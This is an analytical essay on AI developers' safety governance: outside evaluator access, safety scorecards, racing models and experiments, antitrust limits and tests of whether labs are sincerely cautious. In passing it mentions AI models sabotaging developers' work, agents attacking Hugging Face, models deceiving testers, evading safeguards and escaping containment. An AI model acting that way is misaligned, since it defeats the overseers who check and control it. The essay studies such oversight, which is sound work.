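In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. He also recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking, "Why are we having these conversations at all?",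 since Altman had already promised that access. Balesni has reason to be angry with OpenAI, but the terms announced a month later support his account.

The agreements also offer evidence about the race to the top. OpenAI copied Anthropic's idea within days and produced a weaker version two months later. That version was more than an announcement but well short of the employee-like access Altman had endorsed. Transluce, where Stosz now works, expects a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with wider access and information about how test results affect release decisions. If that happens, November's terms will look more like a first step than a retreat.

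The terms that Mowshowitz and Mother Jones describe don't let an assessor stop a training run or block a release. Amodei's proposal relies instead on publicity, which can work if staff, customers or courts respond to a bad report. But a report published months after a release may come too late.

### What METR's reviews have found

METR has shown that an outsider can examine a developer's reasoning in detail. In 2025 it read an unredacted Anthropic report on whether the company's models might sabotage its work, and agreed that the risk was low. It had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations. According to Mowshowitz, METR again judged the risk low a year later but questioned the methods of an Anthropic risk report.

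The second result shows why a reviewer should examine the method as well as the conclusion. A company can reach the right answer through a weak argument when its models aren't yet capable of much harm. The same argument could lead it to the wrong answer about a later model, when a mistake would be more dangerous.

Early in 2026 METR also ran a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before they answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Using one assessor for several companies makes it harder for each to gain an advantage by designing its own test. But the companies took part voluntarily, so METR depended on their continued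 cooperation.

Even a fully independent assessor would struggle to measure how safe a model is. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to learn much from tests about a model's behaviour in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as researchers move from testing one model to many agents working together. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents, so some of the most important behaviour may also be the hardest to test.

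### Scores based on public information

Outsiders can also grade developers without their permission. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, sent developers a survey for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts gave eight companies letter grades based on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance.

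| Company | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.98 |

Anthropic received the best overall grade, but no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise the industry's best grade without having a convincing plan to prevent the danger it warns about most.

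A second set of scores covers promises that companies made to the White House in 2023, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and applied it to 16 companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

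The main weakness of scoring public information is that a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as a company with no security. The developers' answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey raise a similar problem. OpenAI named several outside organisations that had tested its o3 model, including METR and Apollo, while another developer said it had used outside testers but preferred not to identify them. Nobody can check the second answer, and a grader has to decide whether it deserves any credit.

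Different companies came first in the two exercises partly because the graders asked different questions. Suppose one developer scores 90 for openness and 50 for its precautions, and another scores 60 and 70. If openness and precautions count equally, the first developer wins 70 to 65. If precautions count three times as much, the second wins 67.5 to 60. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide who wins, even when everyone agrees on the evidence.

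The scores are still useful because the companies don't write the questions or choose the graders, and a developer can't hide a poor grade. They work best as a record of what each company has disclosed. They can't show whether a company would follow its published rules when doing so was expensive, which is what most of the critics want to know.

### The White House accord and the Illinois law

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 gave little power to anyone outside the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Illinois, by contrast, requires audits by law.

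The accord's pledges are broad, so each company decides what they mean. A law can set a common minimum, but legislators often leave the details to the developer. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Anthropic meets such requirements partly through a separate compliance framework, which Calvin says is weaker than its RSP and has no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. An Illinois auditor who checks companies only against their own frameworks will therefore find fewer violations at companies whose frameworks require less.

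**Choosing the assessor.** Both the accord and a legal duty to be audited bring in outsiders to do some of the measuring. Under the accord, the company picks them and agrees on what they will examine. OpenAI says its four November agreements support its commitments under the accord. With a legal duty, a company can't simply skip the audit in a bad year. But if the company hires and pays the auditor, the auditor has the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat. A state could avoid this conflict by assigning auditors itself, or reduce it by licensing them and checking their work.

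Transluce's agreement shows how little the accord guarantees, because OpenAI counts the assessment towards its commitments even though some of the results will stay secret. A law can protect trade secrets by requiring only a summary to be published, while still giving regulators the full report. Whether an audit law does this depends on what the auditor must hand over and to whom.

The accord and the Illinois law differ most in how easily a developer can change them. A company can leave the accord or reinterpret its promises without asking anyone, and the worst it faces is bad publicity. Since it can't repeal a state law on its own, it would have to lobby for a federal law that overrides the state's, as Anthropic's leaked draft might have done, and persuade Congress in public.

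Large companies could still capture an audit law, and officials could abuse it. These risks are reasons to limit what an auditor can demand and to let companies appeal, but they don't make a developer any better at judging whether it is responsible.

### What would settle the matter

The developers could give up the power to choose their assessors without waiting for Congress. Each could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could use it to pay assessors and assign them by lot, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Cost isn't a serious obstacle, since even $50 million a year would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at the pace of early 2026. Assessors would have to wait before moving to a rival, and the companies would have to accept examiners they had not approved. If a developer refused such a plan while its rivals accepted it, the public would have some reason to think it wanted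 to control who assessed it.

A finding that the developer disputes would give the clearest evidence of who decides. Suppose Apollo concludes that OpenAI's safeguards would miss a model working against the company, and OpenAI disagrees while a profitable release is waiting. If Apollo can publish its reasons and OpenAI delays the release until someone else has checked the fix, outsiders will have had a say in whether the company was being responsible. If OpenAI releases the model anyway, or the evidence is redacted and Apollo's contract ends, the company will have decided alone. The same test applies to Anthropic the first time METR tells it that a risk is not low.

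## Does rivalry among safety-minded groups make development less safe?

A developer has the strongest reason to overrule its assessors when a rival is about to release a better AI model. This pressure can be dangerous even if the rival is careful too. A simple model from 2013 shows how developers that start out careful can still push one another into taking risks.

### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

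*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *m*. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

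Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. Suppose all teams have chosen the same safety level, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε.

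- **What it gains.** Its chance of winning rises by ε/*m*. Winning is worth *s* to it, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/*m*.
- **What it loses.** It already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The expected loss is therefore ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting precautions while the gain is larger than the loss. They stop when the two are equal, because no team can then do better by changing its safety level alone:

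*se*/*m* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *m*/(*ne*).

Safety can't exceed 1, so every team takes full precautions if *m* is at least *ne*. The table gives the results for *m* = 1. Its last two columns come from the paper's other versions of the model, in which teams know something about skill.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety if nobody knows anyone's skill | Risk of disaster in that case | Risk if each team knows only its own skill | Risk if everyone knows everyone's skill |
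|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

No team wants these results. In the first row, each team would be twice as well off if both took full precautions, but either could then improve its own chances by skipping a few of them.

The number *m* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If it were 2 instead of 1, the two teams in the first row would be completely safe. Rivalry should therefore do less harm if talent and computing power decide the race, and more if a developer can overtake its rivals by skipping tests.

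More surprisingly, teams can end up dropping more precautions when they all know one another's skill. The second-best team can work out exactly which precautions it would have to drop to win, and the leader has to drop some of its own to stay ahead. Today's developers can test one another's released models, so they are probably closer to this version than to the one in which nobody knows anything. However, the model only covers information about skill. It doesn't cover what would happen if teams could check one another's precautions, which might reassure them.

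### Why distrust works like enmity

In the model, a team's enmity is how much worse it thinks a rival's success would be than its own, divided by how much worse it thinks a disaster would be than its own success. Worry about AI can therefore raise enmity, if the worry is about a rival succeeding, or lower it, if the worry is about disaster.

Suppose a founder values her own success at 100, a rival's success at 50 and a disaster at 0. Her enmity is 50/100, or 0.5. She then becomes convinced that a disaster could kill everyone, and lowers its value to −100. Her enmity falls to 50/200, or 0.25, because she now cares more about avoiding a disaster than about who wins. Later she decides that her rival would use AGI to become a dictator, and lowers the value of his success to −50. Her enmity rises to 150/200, or 0.75.

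If two founders who both think this way compete with *m* = 1 and no information about skill, they will choose a safety level of about 0.67. That leaves a one-in-three chance of disaster, even though they would have taken full precautions at the start, when both feared disaster less.

Frontier developers often believe both that AI is dangerous and that only they can be trusted with it. In the model, the first belief makes the race safer and the second makes it more dangerous. Sutskever and Brockman's fear that Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship" is of the second kind, because they feared what he would do if he succeeded.

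A team can also want to win because it thinks its rival is careless. If it expects its own AI to work with 90% probability and the rival's with 60%, then by its own estimate winning would make a good outcome 30 percentage points more likely. That gives it a reason to win even if it feels no enmity toward the rival. This is much of Anthropic's reason for staying at the frontier. But if the rival believes the reverse, at least one of them is wrong, and both have a reason to hurry.

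### What the model leaves out

The model has one race and one winner, but several companies are now at the frontier together, and a system can do harm before anyone has won, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, whereas some real precautions also make a product easier to sell.

Teams in the model also can't copy one another's safeguards or build a reputation, and they aren't subject to the same laws. The model therefore can't refute Amodei's race to the top, which is supposed to work through those influences. It does show what they would have to overcome.

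Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and sharing discoveries to reduce enmity, and encouraging teams to merge so that fewer compete. But a merger that lowered the risk of an accident could also give one organisation far more power, and the model doesn't include any harm from that.

The assumption that each team gains by racing may also be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

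They argue that this underestimates the danger of racing, including to the winner, and exaggerates the prize. Their argument is mainly about countries, but it applies to companies too. Suppose the extra danger lowers the value of racing by 1.5 for each side that races. Racing alone then brings 2.5, which is less than the 3 each side gets when neither races. If the other side races, joining in brings 0.5, which is better than the 0 from holding back. Each side should now do whatever it expects the other to do, so restraint can last if both are confident the other will hold back.

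With these numbers, a mistaken belief about a rival can start a race that neither side wants. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the two writers and Matthew Rendall later argued that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, American developers who say they can't slow down because China won't may be helping to create the race they fear.

### An experiment with an AI race

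*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in a race of this kind. The researchers recruited 338 participants online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize.

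Choosing Unsafe also meant that a player who won or tied could lose all their earnings from the game. The risk grew with their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, someone who won after choosing Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They also predicted that people who liked gambling would choose Unsafe more often, and the data did not support that either. The main results come from analyses they carried out afterwards, which are more likely to find patterns that are due to chance.

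In those analyses, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the opponent, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (*p* = 0.002). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

The evidence that players choose Unsafe more often when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each extra step they were ahead. That result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players who were further ahead choosing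 Unsafe more often.

The researchers warn that these are associations, which don't prove that one player's choice caused the other's. They did not randomly assign players to fall behind, so those who did may have differed from the others in other ways. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment did not test whether people take more risks in a race than they would alone. The danger fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, helped fund the work.

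The result about copying is still useful, but it supports both sides of the argument. People were more likely to choose Unsafe after an Unsafe move, which a race to the bottom requires, and more likely to choose Safe after a Safe one, which a race to the top requires.

Fernández Domingos and Han also ran a computer simulation to see which strategies would spread among players who imitate successful ones. When the maximum risk was 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. When it was 90%, the best strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move. Careful play therefore spread when carelessness was more likely to hurt the careless player. A law that made developers pay for the damage their models cause might have a similar effect.

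### Do real developers copy caution or carelessness?

In practice, developers have followed one another toward both stricter and looser safety commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI agreed to embedded evaluators within days of Anthropic doing so. But Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI's framework lets it lower its requirements if a rival is less careful.

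The precautions that spread allowed developers to keep working, whereas the commitment that Anthropic loosened could have stopped it from training a model. This suggests that rivalry weakens precautions that could halt a developer's work, even while it spreads less restrictive ones. But there are few cases, and competition was only one of Anthropic's reasons for the change.

A promise that depends on a rival's behaviour isn't necessarily bad, since the strategy that did best in the high-risk simulation was also conditional. But conditional strategies require each side to see what the other has done, and developers can't see most of each other's safeguards. Suppose two careful developers each copy the other's last move, and in every round each has a 5% chance of wrongly believing that the other has cut corners. Over ten rounds, there is a 64% chance of at least one mistake. The developer that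 makes it cuts corners in response, the other copies that, and the two can keep taking turns doing so.

Developers have also cooperated directly. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the pilot as an example of how rivals can catch problems that one company might miss. Rivalry could even help here, because a competitor has a strong incentive to look for faults. It also has an incentive to exaggerate them, so both companies need to be able to check the results.

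Altman and Musk both supported Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow development. But Murgia pointed out that there was little detail on how this would work, and that the companies insisted they would keep training new models. Relations between the two leading companies were poor enough that in February, Altman and Amodei had refused to hold hands for a group photograph with India's prime minister.

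Competition among evaluators could also weaken their standards. If three insist on the right to publish their findings and a fourth lets the developer decide, the developer can hire the fourth. In their open letter on conflicts of interest, evaluators tried to agree on a common minimum, but a developer can still hire someone who ignores that minimum. Campaigners and their funders may compete for influence too, although a public disagreement, such as whether to ban superintelligence or test each model, isn't evidence that either side is seeking status.

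### The Navier-Stokes dispute

In September 2026 OpenAI and an Anthropic researcher became involved in a quarrel over credit for a mathematical discovery. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward, asks whether a smooth flow can break down under these equations, for example by reaching infinite speed.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been studying closely related problems together. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they worked for almost a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex heavily, and made a breakthrough on 15 August.

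On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that two of the Millennium problems had been solved. It set an unreleased model to work on all those still open. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reported that the effort used about 10,000 agents, that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", and that the model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The agents produced a proof in about 88 hours. OpenAI announced it on 8 September, the day after Buckmaster and Alpöge had hurriedly published their results on a related set of equations.

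Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it had heard about from their work, and whether their private Codex sessions had helped its model. He also said that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster said that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career.

Bubeck gave a different account, reported in TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. He said he had never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. By his account, they had been discussing whether Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he thought an Anthropic employee shouldn't be an author of the rewrite. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. He also said that OpenAI had not seen the pair's work until they released it,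 and that the two proofs differed significantly. TNW noted that no one had independently checked either account.

OpenAI said it had not looked at the pair's data. It said it was unlikely that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

Nobody disputes that rivalry started the project. Altman wrote that OpenAI made the attempt after online reports that Anthropic had solved one of the Millennium problems, because "we were curious if ours could do it too". The rumour was at least partly wrong, because the pair had not solved Navier-Stokes. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize money and described the work as a test of its new model. It may well have been a test, but the value of being first lies in beating others, and OpenAI spent more than the prize was worth to be first.

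The episode is weaker evidence about safety. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, said the model ran on computers with heightened security and no live access to the web. If that is correct, OpenAI kept important precautions in place while it hurried. The dispute does show that a rumour about a competitor can lead a developer to put its most powerful model to work almost immediately. OpenAI did so while it was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack.

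The hurry had a more obvious effect on the mathematics. The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026) reported that leading experts found OpenAI's proof difficult to read. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced their own proof, which they said worked without the specially designed outside force used in OpenAI's. According to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, they published it before they had finished editing because they feared being overtaken. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* noted that nobody outside the team had yet checked it. A badly written proof does little damage, but a developer that rushed a powerful model in the same way might skip tests that matter much more.

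Other companies also competed over who had behaved well. At a summit in Dublin in October, Hassabis said that Google DeepMind believed in working with mathematicians to understand how an answer was reached, instead of producing one "out of the blue". This was a reasonable criticism of OpenAI's approach that also presented DeepMind as the more responsible company.

Bubeck said he had wanted to offer the pair access to OpenAI's internal model, but did not know how to give secret technology to a competitor's employee. Developers would face the same problem if they wanted to examine each other's most dangerous models before release.

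### Cooperation and competition law

Competitors who cooperate on safety also have to consider antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. American courts are especially strict with competitors who agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit what they produce. Even if the companies' motives were good, an agreement between the leading developers to delay their next models would limit what customers could buy.

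Felstead lists several ways developers could work together, including joint tests, reports of accidents and near misses, shared computing power for safety research, common standards and an agreed pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. The four main legal concerns he identifies are limits on output, price fixing, market division and the exchange of commercially sensitive information.

Some forms of cooperation should be much easier to defend than others. If Anthropic tells OpenAI how it caught a model deceiving its testers, both can make safer products and still compete for customers. If they also exchange release dates and prices, each can see when it could charge more or wait longer without losing customers to the other. A joint pause is the hardest to defend, although it would do the most to relieve the pressure in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

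Uncertainty about the law may discourage even legal cooperation. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. Felstead proposes clearer guidance and new laws modelled on existing ones for joint research and information sharing. One existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, limits the damages companies may have to pay over a joint research project if they tell the authorities about it in advance. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer doesn't prevent customers or competitors from suing.

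An intermediary can reduce the risk by passing on a warning about a dangerous flaw without the commercial secrets that came with it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, could play this role. It pays for safety research and runs a voluntary arrangement for sharing information, though Felstead notes that few details of that arrangement are public. The Forum would be more convincing as an intermediary if outsiders could confirm that members weren't using it to discuss prices or keep out new companies.

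Antitrust law excuses only some of the developers' inaction. Each can act alone to publish its safety methods, admit outside assessors or delay its model. They can also jointly ask Congress to slow the whole industry, since American law generally protects companies that lobby together. If Congress then ordered a pause, they would be obeying the law instead of making a private deal.

Some legal limits on cooperation are worth keeping, because a few large developers could agree on expensive safety standards that smaller companies couldn't meet, or call a delay a precaution when they wanted to protect their profits. Any exemption from them should therefore cover particular activities, require the companies to report what they share, and expire unless lawmakers renew it. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project and assist it would need especially close examination, because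 it could remove a major competitor just as another company came close to controlling AGI.

### Evidence that could decide it

In a better experiment, the researchers would include people who play without a rival and would choose at random who starts behind. They could tell some players that their opponent will use the prize to help everyone, and others that the opponent will use it to harm them. If the second group took more risks, that would support the idea that distrust affects risk-taking as enmity does. The risk should also fall on both players, as it would in an AI disaster.

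Company records would provide better evidence about real developers. Auditors could compare how long each company tested its models when a rival had just released a better one and when no rival had. If testing time for similar models regularly fell after a rival's release, for example from 40 days to 25, rivalry would probably be making development less safe. Auditors could also look for safeguards that a company adopted because a competitor had them, without being prompted by a law or an accident. If those safeguards were demanding and common, there would be much stronger evidence for a race to the top than there is now.

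Anthropic's six-week training delay is another test. Its rivals could use that time to get ahead, or they could slow down as well. Their release dates alone won't show which they chose, because companies plan releases months in advance. Auditors would need to compare the schedules OpenAI, Google and the others had before the announcement with their schedules afterwards.

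## Tests for telling caution from competition for position

Outsiders don't yet have such schedules, so they have to judge a developer from its public acts, its promises and the occasional leak. Six questions can help, although they treat each developer as either cautious or seeking position, and real companies are a mix of the two.

### Six questions

One test is whether a developer loses more than it gains by acting cautiously. The reasoning comes from Spence's signalling model, which Ruthenis applied to AI when he asked whether any laboratory had made a real sacrifice for safety. An honest developer can fail the test because caution is sometimes profitable. If hospitals buy only from companies that test their models for months, a company that would have tested anyway profits from the testing and can't prove that it cared about safety. A dishonest developer can also pass by giving up something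 it hardly needs, such as cash in a year when investors are offering more than it can spend.

One test is whether a developer would accept its own proposed rule if the rule restricted it more than anyone else. Yandle's bootleggers would have failed this test, since they supported Sunday closing laws that shut only their legal competitors. But an honest developer might also fail by refusing a rule it expects officials to abuse, and a dishonest one might pass by accepting a rule that costs it $50 million a year and a small rival $10 million, knowing that only the rival would go bankrupt.

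One test is whether someone outside the company judges the result. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years on its alignment teams, argued in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) that every high-risk decision should involve, at a minimum, people without a conflict of interest. He thought that even people who had worked hard to make a system safe would struggle to think critically about its dangers. The test is not conclusive, because an honest developer may have to decide alone when it finds a flaw that attackers could exploit within days, and a dishonest one can hire an assessor that depends on it for future contracts.

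One test is whether a developer keeps the same position when its rank among competitors changes. A call to slow down is less convincing from a company that makes it only when it is behind and needs time to catch up. An honest developer can fail this test because the technology changed at the same time as its rank, and a dishonest one can pass by choosing a position that suits it at any rank, such as opposing a powerful regulator. Saunders suggests a related practice of writing down in advance the conditions for leaving the race, such as a lead so large there is no need to go faster.

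Another test is whether a developer asks for the same policies in private as it does in public. Charlie Bullock was referring to Anthropic's lobbying when he said the company should be judged on its actions. An honest company can fail this test because its lobbyists ask for what the present Congress might pass, which may be less than the company wants, and a dishonest one can pass by leaving awkward requests to a trade association.

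One test is whether the developer would yield to a careful rival, as OpenAI promised to do in its 2018 charter. But an honest developer might refuse because it can't check how careful the rival is, while a dishonest one can promise to yield and then claim that no rival is careful enough.

### How much a result should count

Suppose there are 100 cautious developers and 100 competing for position, and that 80 of the cautious developers and 60 of the others would support a popular transparency law. Of the 140 supporters, 80 are cautious, so learning that a developer supports the law raises the probability that it is cautious from 50% to 57%.

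Now suppose 40 of the cautious developers would give up a large lead over their rivals, but only 5 of the position-minded ones would. Of the 45 that do it, 40 are cautious, so the probability of caution rises to 89%. Fewer cautious developers take this step, but it is much better evidence because the strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely a cautious developer is to take the step than a position-minded one. The ratio is 1.33 for the law and 8 for the lead.

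These figures are invented. Nobody has a sample of developers whose real character is known, so the method can't produce a trustworthy percentage, but it can help a reader decide which of two acts deserves more weight.

Failing a hard test is fairly weak evidence against caution. In the example, 60 cautious developers and 95 position-minded ones would keep their lead, so learning that a company kept its lead lowers the probability that it is cautious only to 39%. Refusing to support the popular law lowers it further, to 33%. Refusing an easy step therefore deserves at least as much suspicion as refusing a very hard one.

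The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate, so two people can read the same evidence correctly and still disagree. A sceptic who begins at 20% should move to 25% after the developer supports the law, and to 67% after it gives up the lead.

Results also add up only if they are independent. Five separate acts, each as weak as supporting the law, would together raise a 50% probability to about 81%. But if one publicity plan produced all five, a reader learns little more from them than from one. This is a problem for lists like the one Amodei published in October, because a company that has decided to look responsible will do many responsible-looking things at once.

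### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for proper precautions. It said it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

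As written, this is an extraordinary commitment, because it binds only OpenAI and would require it to give up what its founders thought most worth having. But OpenAI would not have to do anything until a rival met the condition, and in the meantime the commitment probably helped with recruitment.

OpenAI also kept the right to decide whether a rival was close enough, safety-conscious enough and committed to the right values. Its founders had not thought Hassabis met these criteria when he was ahead of them, so it is hard to say which rival would.

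The suggested trigger might not work in a close race. Suppose four companies are evenly matched, and there is an 80% chance that one of them will reach AGI within two years. If success means getting there first, each company has a 20% chance. None of them is near the threshold, even though the promise was meant to prevent this kind of race.

OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the promise, and the charter was still on its website in June 2026. But the principles Altman published that April left it out, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. They offer something vaguer instead. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιεύει νέο πλαίσιο αρχών για την AGI* (2026), OpenAI accepted that no laboratory could secure a good outcome alone and that it might sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects. OpenAI could work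 with those projects and still compete with them.

In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) said these newer principles guided its work. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that commercial competition drives progress and "helps prevent a concentration of power". That view is respectable, but it is nearly the opposite of the charter's, in which competition late in AGI development was the danger.

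The promise's legal standing has also been uncertain. The campaign group Not For Private Gain compared versions of OpenAI's corporate structure in its *November update*. In one, the promise would lapse by default. In another, where state attorneys general would oversee 20 requirements, it would survive with the rest of the charter, but the non-profit would not govern AGI once it was developed.

Saunders saw no serious attempt inside OpenAI to find a way out of the race, apart from one proposal that went nowhere. He thought the promise to assist a rival was mostly unrealistic. His account is not neutral, because he left on bad terms after OpenAI gave departing staff agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised it. But he worked there while the promise was supposed to be in force.

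For these reasons, OpenAI's 2018 promise is weak evidence of caution, more like supporting a popular law than giving up a lead. OpenAI could strengthen the promise by confirming that it still applies and naming an outside panel to decide when a rival qualifies. Neither step would slow its work today, so a refusal would count against the company.

### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly pitching its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, and the text leaked. On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz collected the first reactions from people who had read it.

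Under the draft, frontier developers would continuously employ independent auditors. The auditors would have better access to information than under the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced that summer. Companies would have to report any model that broke out of containment and reached outside systems. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, even one that a company used only internally.

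In return, the federal law would override state rules on frontier risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. One critic said it would replace almost all of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The states would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability, but Calvin thought they would lose the power to suspend a model that threatened their citizens with catastrophe.

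Only the federal government could then stop a model, and Calvin called the standard it would have to meet "absurdly high". The government would have to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The head of the agency would have to explain in detail why nothing else would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not defer to that explanation. The court would also have to consider how a restriction would harm the developer, but would not be instructed to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.

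Bullock was kinder at first, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and noting that other frontier developers had not offered even that much. But the draft gave regulators almost no power to write new rules, a power the FRONTIER Act gave them. It also did not require auditors to have a government licence, and Bullock expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

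Bores, the New York legislator, compared the draft with a framework Anthropic had published in June. The framework said that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores thought the draft was weaker than that, so by Anthropic's own standard it should not have overridden state law.

Cimino replied for Anthropic that the draft put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. He said that some members of Congress would not support a safety law unless it also limited regulation somewhere, and that a power to halt models needed safeguards against abuse. But he agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Anthropic was also looking for ways to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

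Cimino compared the blocking power to other emergency powers, those for workplace safety and chemical hazards, where officials can weigh ordinary harms against benefits. Mowshowitz was not persuaded. A mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so he wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards.

The draft is a poor match for Anthropic's public proposals, and it is unusually good evidence because Anthropic did not write it for the public. Cimino's explanation that it was a compromise is plausible, but negotiators normally open by asking for more than they expect to get, so a company that wanted strong rules could have proposed a strong bill and let Congress weaken it. Proposing a weak bill makes more sense if the company thought its first readers would refuse to discuss anything stronger.

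It is less clear whether Anthropic was avoiding a rule that would bind it. Bullock himself suggested an honest reason for weakening the government's emergency powers, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them. Anthropic had good grounds to fear this after its dispute with the Pentagon.

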